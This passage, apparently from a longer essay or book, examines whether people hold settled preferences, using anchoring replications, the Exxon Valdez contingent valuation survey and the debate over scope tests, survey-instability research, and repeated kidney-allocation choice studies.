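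In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) ran three new experiments to find out why the two teams had disagreed, varying the features that might matter. The effect appeared whether students used their social security numbers or drew a numbered card, whether they took part in a class or a laboratory, and even when they first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across 30 product results from five studies, including the original and the failed replication, the average correlation was 0.27. An extra dollar in the random number raised bids by about 23 cents.

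They did find that anchors covering the range of prices people found plausible worked better. Almost nobody would pay $25 for the chocolates, for instance, so it makes little difference whether the opening figure is $25 or $75. Students in the failed replication put low values on many of the goods, which may explain some but not all of the gap between the teams' results.

This can't explain the null result that Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) report in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They gave 316 people in Amsterdam the chance to sell a bottle of wine that cost €6 or €7.50 in the shops. Participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to get an opening price between €0 and €9.90, a range that covers most of what anyone would plausibly ask. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and those with low rolls asked for €5.79. An extra euro in the opening price raised the asking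 price by about 2 cents. The upper end of the margin of error is 14 cents, well below the 23 cents in Yoon's pooled data.

Ioannidis and his co-authors think the difference depends on whether people take the number for a hint. They collected 19 studies in which people's answers had real consequences. Anchors had a sizeable effect when people could have thought them informative, especially for unfamiliar goods, and no effect when they were obviously random. If they are right, people mistake the number for information, and it does not directly change their preferences.

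That conclusion depends heavily on how the team sorted the studies. They put only two papers in the transparently random group, their own and Fudenberg's. They put Yoon's experiments in the other group because the instructions never ruled out a link between the card and the true price. Yet some of Yoon's students drew their cards from a deck of a hundred, which may not have seemed any less random than a number from a computer.

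Even if the hint explanation is correct, it only partly supports the view that people have prior preferences. Someone who would enjoy a keyboard enough to pay $80 should still bid no more than $30 if she thinks the shop sells it for $30, so a hint about shop prices can reasonably change her bid. That reasoning doesn't apply to an unpleasant sound, which has no shop price. But the evidence from the sound experiments is also weaker than it first appeared. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the first of them with 116 people and found a gap of 0.22 standard deviations between the high and low groups, too small to distinguish from chance.

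Larger reviews reached similar conclusions. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of buying and selling prices and described strong, consistent early results followed by weaker, less consistent ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026) analysed 2,601 results on anchoring of every kind, including factual estimates. The overall effect was large, at 0.83 standard deviations, but it shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives to answer well, both of which were true of the original wine experiment.

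For ordinary shop goods, a random number probably moves bids by between nothing and a quarter of that number, and threefold differences are unlikely. The effect may be larger for unfamiliar experiences, though few of those experiments have been closely replicated. Experience may also protect people. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024), in *It's education, not gender*, found that anchors had more influence on the wage demands of people with less education and less time in the labour market.

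Surveys about public goods rarely use openly random numbers. In an experiment by Green and colleagues (1998), which Yoon and colleagues describe, people first said whether they would pay a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds from offshore oil spills, and then gave the most they would pay. Higher opening amounts produced higher maximums. The respondents had no shop price to go by and could easily have taken the opening amount as a hint about the cost, so the conditions favored anchoring.

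## The Exxon Valdez survey and the dispute over willingness to pay

Some years before the seabird experiment, a much larger survey asked Americans about an oil spill for use in a lawsuit. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil that fouled more than 1,000 miles of shoreline. Alaska sued Exxon. Part of the claim concerned people who fished or boated in the area, but the state also wanted compensation for the rest of the American public, most of whom would never go there.

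Economists call what these people lost passive-use value, which is what someone would give up to keep a place or species in good condition even if they never visited or used it. Economists can infer something about what anglers value from what they pay to travel, but people who are just glad the Sound exists do nothing an economist could observe, so the only way to put a figure on their loss is to ask them.

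Economists who counted only lost recreation put the damage at about $4 million. In *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, their report to Alaska's attorney general on the state's survey, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) estimated lost passive use value at $2.8 billion, about 700 times as much. Nearly the whole claim therefore depended on interviews with people unfamiliar with Alaska.

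### How the survey reached $2.8 billion

The team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups and four pilot surveys. From January 1991, professional interviewers called at 1,423 occupied homes chosen at random across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. No Alaskan household happened to be in the sample, so hardly any respondents used the Sound themselves.

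Interviews lasted about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of that time explaining what the respondent might be paying for. They showed maps and photographs and said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species faced extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. They also said that without action, another spill would almost certainly do the same damage within ten years, but that two Coast Guard ships could prevent this by escorting every tanker through the Sound. The oil companies would pay part of the cost, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

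Respondents then said how they would vote if the programme cost their household a randomly assigned amount of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Those who voted for the programme heard a higher amount next, and everyone else heard a lower one. The team preferred votes to open-ended questions because votes give respondents an incentive to answer truthfully. Respondents who think the government will act on the result and can make everybody pay can do no better than vote yes if the programme is worth the price to them and no if it isn't.

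When the team had no clear reason to prefer one design over another, they chose the one likely to produce a lower estimate of willingness to pay. They showed no pictures of oiled birds, counted "not sure" as a vote against, and had interviewers read out respectable reasons for voting no. Near the end of the interview, people who had voted yes without much conviction could change their votes, and ten did.

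Carson and his co-authors estimated from the two votes that the median household would pay $31. They multiplied this by 90,838,000 English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, with an error range of $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion.

The total that Americans would pay is the mean times the number of households. The team instead multiplied by the median, the price at which half would vote yes, because the mean depends heavily on assumptions about the few people who would pay most. In a later account of the survey, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) gave a cautious lower limit for the mean of about $54, or $4.9 billion in total, and another estimate of $79, or $7.2 billion. The team also thought that willingness to pay was the wrong measure in principle. Since the public already owned the Sound, they thought the right question was how much compensation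 people would accept for the damage. But respondents tend to find that question implausible, and the team expected it to produce a larger figure.

### What respondents had in mind

Most respondents had some relevant concern before the interviewer arrived. When asked about the worst environmental accidents of their lifetimes, 53% named the Exxon Valdez without prompting, and 81% said protecting coasts from oil spills was very or extremely important to them. But fewer than 2% of households had ever visited the Sound, and probably few people had worked out what an escort fleet was worth to them. In the terms used earlier, a typical respondent's preference was unformulated.

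The follow-up votes give some idea of how much the questioning then contributed. Because the first figure was random, we can compare support for the programme at the same price among people who had started from different figures. These percentages come from adding together the response categories that Carson and colleagues published:

| First cost mentioned | Would pay $10 | Would pay $30 | Would pay $60 | Would pay $120 |
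|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 45% | not asked | not asked |
| $30 | 63% | 52% | 26% | not asked |
| $60 | not asked | 60% | 51% | 21% |
| $120 | not asked | not asked | 46% | 34% |

Procedure invariance requires the figures in each column to match. They nearly match at $10, but at $60, half of those who heard that price first would pay it, compared with only a quarter of those who first heard $30.

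The team expected something like this. They argued that respondents take the first figure as an estimate of the real cost. A higher second figure makes them suspect that the government will waste the difference, and a lower one makes them suspect that it will deliver something worse. Their answers differ because they are judging different offers, so their values may still be stable. This explains why a price often got less support when it was asked second, but not why support at $30 was highest among people who had first heard $60. Anchoring explains the $30 column well, but it predicts that people who started at $120 would have been the most willing to pay $60, and they weren't. Each version had only about 260 respondents, so the smaller gaps could be chance. The drop from 51% to 26% is too large to be chance, and on either explanation the second answer depended on the first question.

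Respondents also differed about what they thought they would be paying for. Only 43% said they had assumed that, without the programme, the next spill would do about as much damage as the last one. Others expected more damage or less, and many doubted that the escort ships would prevent all of it. When the team adjusted for these beliefs, and for people who objected that Exxon should pay the whole cost, median willingness to pay rose to $48.

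The overall result was nevertheless stable. Two years later, another survey organisation gave the same questionnaire to a new national sample and got almost identical estimates. This is good evidence that people were not answering at random, but much weaker evidence that they already held those values, since a questionnaire that leads people to construct an answer should lead similar people to construct similar answers. The students in Ariely's experiment also produced orderly prices from an arbitrary starting point.

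### Whether the survey changed what Exxon paid

Two economists who defend the method give incompatible accounts of what happened next. Carson (2012) writes in *Contingent Valuation* that the parties settled for about $3 billion after Exxon saw the survey's results. But Randall (1993) writes in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation* that Exxon agreed to pay $1.1 billion before the contingent valuation studies were complete.

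The amounts are easier to reconcile than the timing. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's official summary, *Settlement*, lists $900 million in civil payments over ten years, $100 million in criminal restitution, and a fine of $150 million, of which the court forgave $125 million. Excluding the forgiven amount, the total is $1.025 billion. The $1.1 billion figure appears to include up to $100 million more that Exxon might owe for damage discovered later. Carson explains in a footnote that his $3 billion also includes about $2 billion that Exxon spent on spill response and restoration. That money was not compensation for lost passive use, and Exxon had spent most of it before the settlement.

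Exxon and the two governments announced their first deal in March 1991, when the national interviews were just ending. The next month the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a judge had rejected the criminal fine as too small, and the deal collapsed. The parties then negotiated a similar deal, which the court approved on 9 October 1991. Alaska's team delivered its report in November 1992, so Randall is right that the settlement came before the finished study.

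But preliminary figures were already circulating by then. In August 1991 *The Economist* reported that Alaska's pilot work put the value of protecting the Sound at $3 billion. Campbell (1991), in *Statement of David C. Campbell regarding the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Settlement*, complained to a congressional committee that the civil settlement fell far short of this figure. He calculated that $1 billion in payments was worth only about $475 million after allowing for the ten-year schedule and Exxon's tax deductions.

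Exxon's negotiators could therefore have known roughly what the survey would show, though among these sources only Carson reports that Exxon was shown the results. The survey probably didn't determine how much Exxon paid. In October 1991, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Secret Studies Put Spill Damage at $15 Billion* reported that many people associated with the government studies thought their results had played virtually no role in the settlement terms. It traced the settlement figure of about $1 billion to Alaska's governor, Walter Hickel, who had mentioned a billion dollars to a reporter in late 1990, before the national survey began. Government lawyers had also decided that the survey method was too risky to defend at a trial. At most, the survey probably added to Exxon's worries about going to court.

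### The Arrow and Solow panel

Because the parties settled, no judge or jury had to decide whether the $2.8 billion estimate was credible. The argument moved to the federal rules on environmental damages. In 1992 Exxon held a conference where economists presented research that the company had paid for and generally concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. Meanwhile, government agencies were considering whether to allow passive-use claims. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing some of the new rules, asked a panel of six to examine contingent valuation.

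Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel. Both sides of the lawsuit had connections to it. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had advised Alaska's team, and the Los Angeles Times had reported that Arrow was doing research for Exxon.

The panel concluded in 1993 that contingent valuation could produce estimates good enough for a court to start from, provided that the survey met strict conditions. These were the main ones:

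- Trained interviewers should question a random sample of the public in person, and most of the people selected should take part.
- Respondents should vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, and should not have to name their own maximum.
- The description of the programme should be accurate, and researchers should test the questionnaire thoroughly beforehand.
- Follow-up questions should check whether people understood and believed the scenario, and why they voted as they did.
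- Where there is a choice of design, researchers should prefer the one that gives a lower value.
- The results should pass a scope test, which checks whether stated willingness to pay rises when more of the good is on offer.

Alaska's survey met most of these conditions before the panel wrote them, but it had no scope test, because every respondent valued preventing the same spill. Carson and colleagues could only point out that people who expected the next spill to do more damage would pay more to prevent it. They called this "suggestive evidence", which seems fair, because people who care a great deal about oil spills may also expect worse ones, and their concern would then explain both answers.

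### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The panel's worry about scope came partly from a study presented at Exxon's conference. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, told shoppers that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and asked what they would pay to prevent it. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

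Few economists would insist that the third group should have offered a hundred times as much as the first, since people have limited money and may care less about the thousandth bird than about the first. But an increase of only 10% for a hundred times as many birds suggests that the number of birds had little effect on the answers.

Carson has a good reply. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the whole population, which was "much less than 1%" in the first version, "less than 1%" in the second and "about 2%" in the third. He thinks a professional ecologist would have seen little difference between these. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

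Randall also objected that the researchers recruited people in shopping centres and asked them to state the most they would pay, the format that specialists trusted least. A few people always give enormous answers to such questions, and he complained that the researchers kept these in the analysis, which makes a real difference between groups harder to detect.

These replies weaken the bird study as evidence that scope never matters, but they don't restore the simple reading of the $80. If Carson is right, respondents were paying to protect a population from serious decline and attached little value to each bird that died. A court charging a company for 20,000 dead birds would then need to know which concern respondents were paying for, and it couldn't learn that from the dollar figure alone.

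### Rescue equipment for $25 or $1

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing Public Goods*, found a related problem in a telephone survey in Vancouver about what people would pay for better equipment and trained staff for rescues after disasters. Respondents who were asked only about this gave a median answer of $25. A second group first said what they would pay for disaster preparedness in general, and then how much of that should go to rescue equipment and staff. Their median was $16. A third group started with a sum for environmental services of all kinds, then said how much of it should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. Their median for rescue equipment and staff was $1.

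Kahneman and Knetsch called this the embedding effect, in which a good seems to be worth much less when people value it as part of a larger package. Median willingness to pay was $50 for both packages, environmental services and disaster preparedness, even though the first included the second. Kahneman and Knetsch thought that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the feeling of having contributed to a good cause, and that a small cause can provide almost as much of that feeling as a large one.

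The effect can be large in other surveys too. The *Economist* article that Campbell gave the committee mentioned an American study in which people said they would pay $90 for clean air in the Grand Canyon when asked about nothing else, but only $16 when they also had to consider cleaner air in Chicago and the eastern states.

Economists point out that their theory predicts some of this. Someone who has already paid for clean air in Chicago has less money left for the Grand Canyon and may feel that she has done something about air pollution. A good should therefore be worth less when it comes later in a sequence of purchases. Kahneman and Knetsch's third group also had a different task, because they were dividing up a sum they had already named. A person may think that only a dollar of her $50 should go to rescue equipment because the other services need the money more.

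Even if all of these people had reasonable, settled preferences, the survey's sponsor would still have to choose whether to ask about the Grand Canyon alone or as part of a list, and in this case the choice changes the result by a factor of more than five. Carson's team asked about Prince William Sound alone. They argued that the value of a good when people buy it first comes closest to the compensation they would have demanded for losing it. This argument comes from economic theory, not from respondents who had never thought about how the Sound compared with other causes.

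### The adding-up test

A scope test asks only whether people will pay more for more. Peter Diamond, one of the economists at Exxon's conference, proposed a stricter test that takes the effect of earlier purchases into account. Write W(A) for the most that a household would pay for one good, and W(A and B) for the most it would pay for two goods together. Write W(B after A) for the most it would pay for the second good once it has the first and has paid W(A) for it. Then:

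**W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B after A)**

Suppose you would pay at most $30 to protect one marsh. Because $30 is your limit, paying it to protect the marsh leaves you exactly as well off as you were at the start. You can then protect a second marsh, for which you would pay at most $15. If you pay that too, you are again exactly as well off as at the start, with both marshes protected and $45 gone. So $45 must also be the most you would have paid for both marshes at once.

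The equation holds whether the second marsh is worth less to you than the first or the same. So people can consistently offer $30 for either marsh alone but only $45 for both. The survey has a problem if one group offers $30 for the first marsh, a second group offers $30 for the second marsh on top of the first, and a third offers only $35 for the two together. Those answers pass a scope test, because $35 is more than $30. But the parts add up to $60, so the answers can't all come from the same settled preferences.

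Carson accepts the logic but doubts that the test is practical, because the second group has to imagine that the first marsh is already protected and that they have paid for it. He also cites an experiment by Bateman and colleagues (1997) in which students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza. He suggests that if people fail the test with things they buy every week, a failure in a survey doesn't show that surveys are to blame.

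This works quite well as a defence of survey research. But it also suggests that people's values may be unsettled even for pizza, which weakens the case for treating survey answers as a record of settled values.

### An attitude expressed in dollars

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, proposed that the number of birds makes so little difference because people who answer these questions are usually expressing an attitude, meaning how strongly they feel for or against something. The question calls up a typical image, such as one exhausted bird covered in oil, and the respondent picks a sum of money that seems to match how much the image upsets her. Since the image is of one bird whether the questionnaire mentions 2,000 or 200,000, the sum barely changes.

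The account also predicts that people will rank causes in much the same order whether they state a payment, rate a cause's importance or say how strongly they support action, because all three answers would express the same attitude. The dollar amounts should vary much more, because respondents have no standard for converting the strength of a feeling into dollars. The 1979 experiment on causes of death is consistent with both predictions, since its two groups agreed on the order but not on the dollar amounts.

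If Kahneman and his co-authors are right, a government could still learn whether people care more about seabirds or air quality by ranking the answers. It would go wrong only if it treated $80 as a price, added it up over millions of households and compared the total with the cost of the netting.

The Alaska survey is harder to explain with the attitude account than the bird study is. Respondents voted on a tax rather than picking a number to match a feeling. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120, and people with higher incomes were willing to pay more. Only three of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 2% of their income. People who thought the escort ships wouldn't work were much less willing to pay for them. So many respondents seem to have been weighing costs and results in some way. A defender of the attitude account can reply that feelings may determine whether people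 favor the plan, while the price determines whether they vote for it. The table above does show that respondents' idea of an acceptable price was easy to change.

### How often surveys pass

Carson argues that whether a survey passes a scope test depends on how carefully it is done. In a 1997 review, he found 30 tests in which people asked about the larger good offered more than a separate group asked about the smaller one. He gives particular weight to two large surveys with face-to-face interviews, one about DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles and the other about mining near Kakadu National Park in Australia. In both, people offered almost twice as much for the larger version.

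A list of successes doesn't show how often surveys fail. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed about a hundred studies with scope tests. A little over a third clearly passed and about a sixth clearly failed. In the rest, people responded to scope on some measures or for some goods but not others. These results are much better than the bird study suggests, but still poor for such an easy test.

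Even a clear pass can be hard to interpret. After a BP well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government commissioned a survey similar in scale to Alaska's. In *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) reported that households would pay an average of $136 to prevent one set of injuries to the Gulf, and $153 to prevent a larger set that added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other wildlife. The larger figure implied a national total of $17.2 billion.

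The survey passed its scope test, but economic theory cannot settle whether $17 was a reasonable amount to add for the dolphins and corals. As Randall had already observed about the studies of the early 1990s, the theory does not specify how quickly people's interest in additional wildlife should decline. Someone who thinks the dolphins mattered a lot will take the $17 as a sign that respondents were expressing general concern about the Gulf, while someone who thinks most people wanted above all to prevent another disaster will find it sensible.

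### Hausman's verdict and the replies to it

In 1994 Diamond and Jerry Hausman, who had edited the papers from Exxon's conference, argued that having no number was better than using one from a contingent valuation. Hausman was then less pessimistic than Diamond, but in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012) he wrote that another two decades of research had persuaded him of Diamond's view. He gave three reasons: surveys overstate what people would really pay, produce large gaps between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and suffer from embedding and scope problems.

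The first of these is hypothetical bias, the tendency to promise more money in a survey than one would actually pay. Carson, writing in the same issue, doesn't deny that it occurs. A review of experiments by Murphy and colleagues (2005) found that people who knew the payment was hypothetical typically offered 1.35 times as much as people who really had to pay. But Carson argues that a good survey is different because respondents believe that their answers might affect policy and that they would have to pay the tax.

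He also compared surveys with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake or how much extra they pay for a house with cleaner air. Over 616 comparisons, the survey figures averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. This is reassuring for goods like these, but the same test can't be done for passive use, which leaves no behaviour to compare and accounted for nearly all of Alaska's $2.8 billion. Referendums offer the closest check. In the few American cases where a survey used almost the same wording as a ballot measure, it predicted the vote well. That supports the claim that people say how they would vote, though voters may also be making up their minds in the booth.

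Carson replies that theory predicts a large gap between what people would pay for a public good and what they would accept to give it up when the good has no close substitute, and that people show similar gaps in markets. He concludes that the main objections of the early 1990s have either been answered or apply to ordinary purchases as well.

Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) made a similar case in *From Hopeless to Curious?*. They accused Hausman of selecting the unfavourable studies from a large and mixed literature. They saw the remaining anomalies as a reason for curiosity and further research rather than for abandoning the method.

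Hausman had complained that hardly anyone ran adding-up tests. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran one in *An Adding-Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015). They used the design of a survey about a polluted river and lake in Oklahoma, which other researchers had carried out for the state's lawsuit against poultry companies. Separate groups valued the whole clean-up and successive parts of it. The values of the parts added up to much more than the value of the whole, so the survey failed the test.

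John Whitehead, who co-wrote the reply to Hausman, then reanalysed the data from Desvousges and his colleagues. He found that support for the clean-up did not always fall as its price rose, and that many people would still pay the highest price. With data like these, the estimate of average willingness to pay depends heavily on the statistical method. Desvousges and his colleagues had used one that makes few assumptions about the pattern of answers. With most of the other standard methods Whitehead tried, he could no longer reject the hypothesis that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole.

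His result makes the failure less certain, but it doesn't show that the survey passed. When estimates are very imprecise, a test is unlikely to reject almost any hypothesis, even that the parts add up to twice the whole. And if respondents had no settled limit, we would expect support to fall only slowly and unevenly as the price rises. The exchange shows at most that the Oklahoma data are too poor to decide the matter.

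Research in this field has tended to suit whoever paid for it. Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute funded the bird study and others like it, while Alaska funded the survey that produced the $2.8 billion figure. Carson discloses that he has worked for government agencies on damage claims for much of his career. These interests don't make either side's data false, but they help explain why one side mostly tested cheap surveys, the other mostly defended expensive ones, and neither had much interest in finding out which parts of an answer are reliable.

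Official guidance in the United States still takes the middle position. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to replace its 2023 instructions on regulatory analysis, known as Circular A-4, with the 2003 version. That version allows agencies to use stated preferences. But it tells them to remind respondents of their budgets and of substitutes, to probe beyond general attitudes such as the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, and to check that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, both within one respondent's answers and across respondents. It doesn't require an adding-up test.

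### What passing a scope test would prove

Passing a scope test shows that respondents noticed how much of the good was on offer and preferred more of it to less. This matters because a government can't use answers that ignore quantity to decide how much to buy. But it doesn't show that respondents had a settled value. Ana and Ben would pass a scope test, and Ariely's listeners would easily have passed one. The listeners wanted more money for longer screams, but the amounts they wanted still depended on the first price they had heard.

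A researcher could combine the two designs by telling some respondents about a small programme and others about a large one, and varying the first price at random within each group. If the first price had little effect on the sums people gave, and the size of the programme had a sensible effect, there would be much better reason to think the sums reflected values that people already held before the survey. An adding-up test would strengthen that case further, if the estimates were precise enough. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic instead proposed replacing these surveys with structured interviews that help people work out their values.

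How much the dispute matters depends on what the survey is used to decide. Around two-thirds of respondents would pay $10 for the escort ships, whether the interviewer started at $10 or at $30. So if the ships cost each household less than $10, the survey is good evidence that most people would want them. The Coast Guard introduced a similar programme after the spill, and escort vessels have since taken control of several tankers in trouble. But a court awarding damages needs a single total, and each $1 change in the median changes that total by about $91 million. At $60 a household, the evidence for majority support depends on which price the interviewer mentioned first.

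## The same kidney patients, judged again days later

The repeat of the Alaska survey used a new sample, so it could not show whether a person would give the same answer twice. To find that out, a researcher has to ask the same people the same question again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers.

Political scientists surveyed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about issues such as school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. In the best-known analysis of the answers, published in 1964, Philip Converse found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

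Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, gives two reasons Converse doubted that many people had changed their minds. National totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to match those in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, but if people's views had been gradually changing, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

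Converse concluded that some people held a firm opinion on an issue and repeated it every time, while the rest had none and picked an answer more or less at random, to be polite or to hide their ignorance. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. Suppose that 30 people in 100 hold a firm opinion and the other 70 choose their answers by coin flip. About 35 of the 70 will give the same answer twice by chance, so 65 in 100 will look consistent, which is Converse's 13 in 20. More than half of those consistent people will have no opinion.

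Converse used the third interview to test this model. If it is right, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. On the question about housing and power, the model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well, and he accepted that a few people had really changed their minds about those.

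Other evidence in Smith's review suggests that people often hide that they have no opinion. In a 1978 survey, 4.7% of respondents said they didn't know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. In a Gallup poll, 96% had an opinion about how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether it was balanced.

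### Vague questions or wavering people

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. He reanalysed Converse's data and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague wording and vague answer categories. In the simplest model of this kind, each person has a fixed position, and each answer equals that position plus an error that is new every time:

**correlation between two interviews = variance of positions / (variance of positions + variance of errors)**

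The formula does not include the time between interviews, so poor questions would make answers agree as badly after two years as after four, as Converse found. This pattern is evidence against gradual changes of mind, but it is consistent with both a public that has few opinions and a public that has firm opinions but is asked bad questions.

If the errors are random, they should largely cancel out when a researcher averages many questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, did this for broad areas such as moral issues and government involvement in the economy, and found much more stable preferences. This is good evidence that most people have some preferences before they are interviewed. But a person can reliably favor a larger role for government without having considered who should build power stations. Averaging would reveal her general leaning and cancel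 out whatever she improvised about power stations, so it does little to show that she had a view on them.

Smith doubted that a sharp line separates having an opinion from having none. Some respondents don't know what the question refers to, and others understand it but don't care. Still others had no view beforehand but answer with a real reaction formed on the spot. Converse's model has no separate category for this last group, who construct their preferences when asked.

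*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, by Jenke and King (2026), rejects both explanations. The two political scientists repeated questions within a single survey, a few minutes apart, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents contradicted themselves, though nothing relevant could have changed in those minutes. Jenke and King also compared four questions from a major election survey with better-worded versions, and none of the rewordings had a detectable effect on how often people contradicted themselves.

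The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency to "intrinsic human stochasticity", an element of chance in how people decide. In one experiment, described by the trade publication PPC Land, they told people that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being better for them, then asked them to choose between the two four times. On average, 45% chose the other candidate at least once. That is weak evidence of randomness, because someone who picks the other candidate one time in four is arguably following a rule, though a bad one. The effect of time pressure is more convincing, since about half of respondents contradicted themselves when they had two seconds to answer, but only 26% did when they had six.

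Jenke and King's case against Converse is weaker. They argue that people must have real preferences because thousands of surveys have found systematic patterns in the answers. But 30 people in 100 with firm opinions can produce a pattern even if everyone else is guessing.

### Choosing who gets the kidney

Questions about medical priorities can be much less vague than questions about the role of government. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described pairs of fictional patients in plain facts and figures and asked participants which patient should get the only available kidney. They were interested in AI systems that would make such decisions using models of people's moral judgements. Researchers who build these models usually ask each person only once.

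Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and the facts in a different order to make them harder to recognise. Here are two of the repeated pairs from the second of the team's two studies:

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Contested pair: A | Contested pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
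| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

The team measured each person's stability on each pair:

**stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the pair**

The first study recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who answered at least half the questions. Only one of its pairs turned out to be properly contested, and average stability on that pair was 89.7%. The second study recruited 82 people and analysed 52. Stability was at least 99% on all three easy pairs, but between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

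A score of 86% is less impressive than it sounds because the lowest possible score is 50%. A person's usual patient is defined as the one they choose at least half the time. Someone flipping a coin would average about 66% over six showings, since one patient usually comes up more often by luck.

The score also hides how often two single surveys would conflict. Suppose that someone chooses patient A 85% of the time and that each answer is independent of the last. She contradicts herself if she chooses A and then B, or B and then A:

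(0.85 × 0.15) + (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.255

So about a quarter of the time, a person's answer in a second survey would reverse their answer in the first. The rate is somewhat lower in a group that averages 85%, because some people are more stable than others. If half the group never wavers and the other half is 70% stable, the less stable half will contradict themselves in 42% of pairs of surveys, which makes the group average 21%.

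Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. After each choice in the second study, participants were asked to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the contested pair in the table, those departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

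Close calls explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each fact, then used those weights to score every patient. On contested pairs, people's choices were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer (a correlation of 0.43). As the team points out, some of these people may have been indifferent, in which case they could choose differently on different days without changing their minds. Others may have had no ranking of the two patients. Repeating identical pairs can't distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking, but adding a year of life to one patient might, like the extra hundred dollars in the example of the two jobs.

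### Fitting a model to each session

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Participants now saw eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. They departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other.

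The team also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model estimates how heavily the person weighed each fact, and it can predict choices between patients the person never saw. To compare two sessions, the team had both models judge thousands of random pairs and corrected their rate of agreement for luck:

**model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

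If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Scores tended to be lower for sessions further apart in time, though the correlation was only −0.12.

Models from different sessions can differ even when a person's values haven't changed, because 60 answers are not enough to determine anyone's weights. Boerstler's team checked this by inventing a participant who always followed the same rules. Models from this participant's different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs in the second study, compared with 79.6% for real people. So about half of the disagreement between a real person's session models would probably have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

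The same caution applies to the comparison between different people, which understates how much people agree with themselves. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less than two models of the same person did. But Boerstler's team used all of each person's sessions to build the models of different people, whereas each model in the same-person comparison came from a single session. The single-session models had much less data and so more error, which lowered their agreement.

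### Changing one's mind out loud

We can learn little from choices and fitted weights about why someone answered differently. In another study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to explain their reasoning. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and then talked through three pairs, two of them from Boerstler's study.

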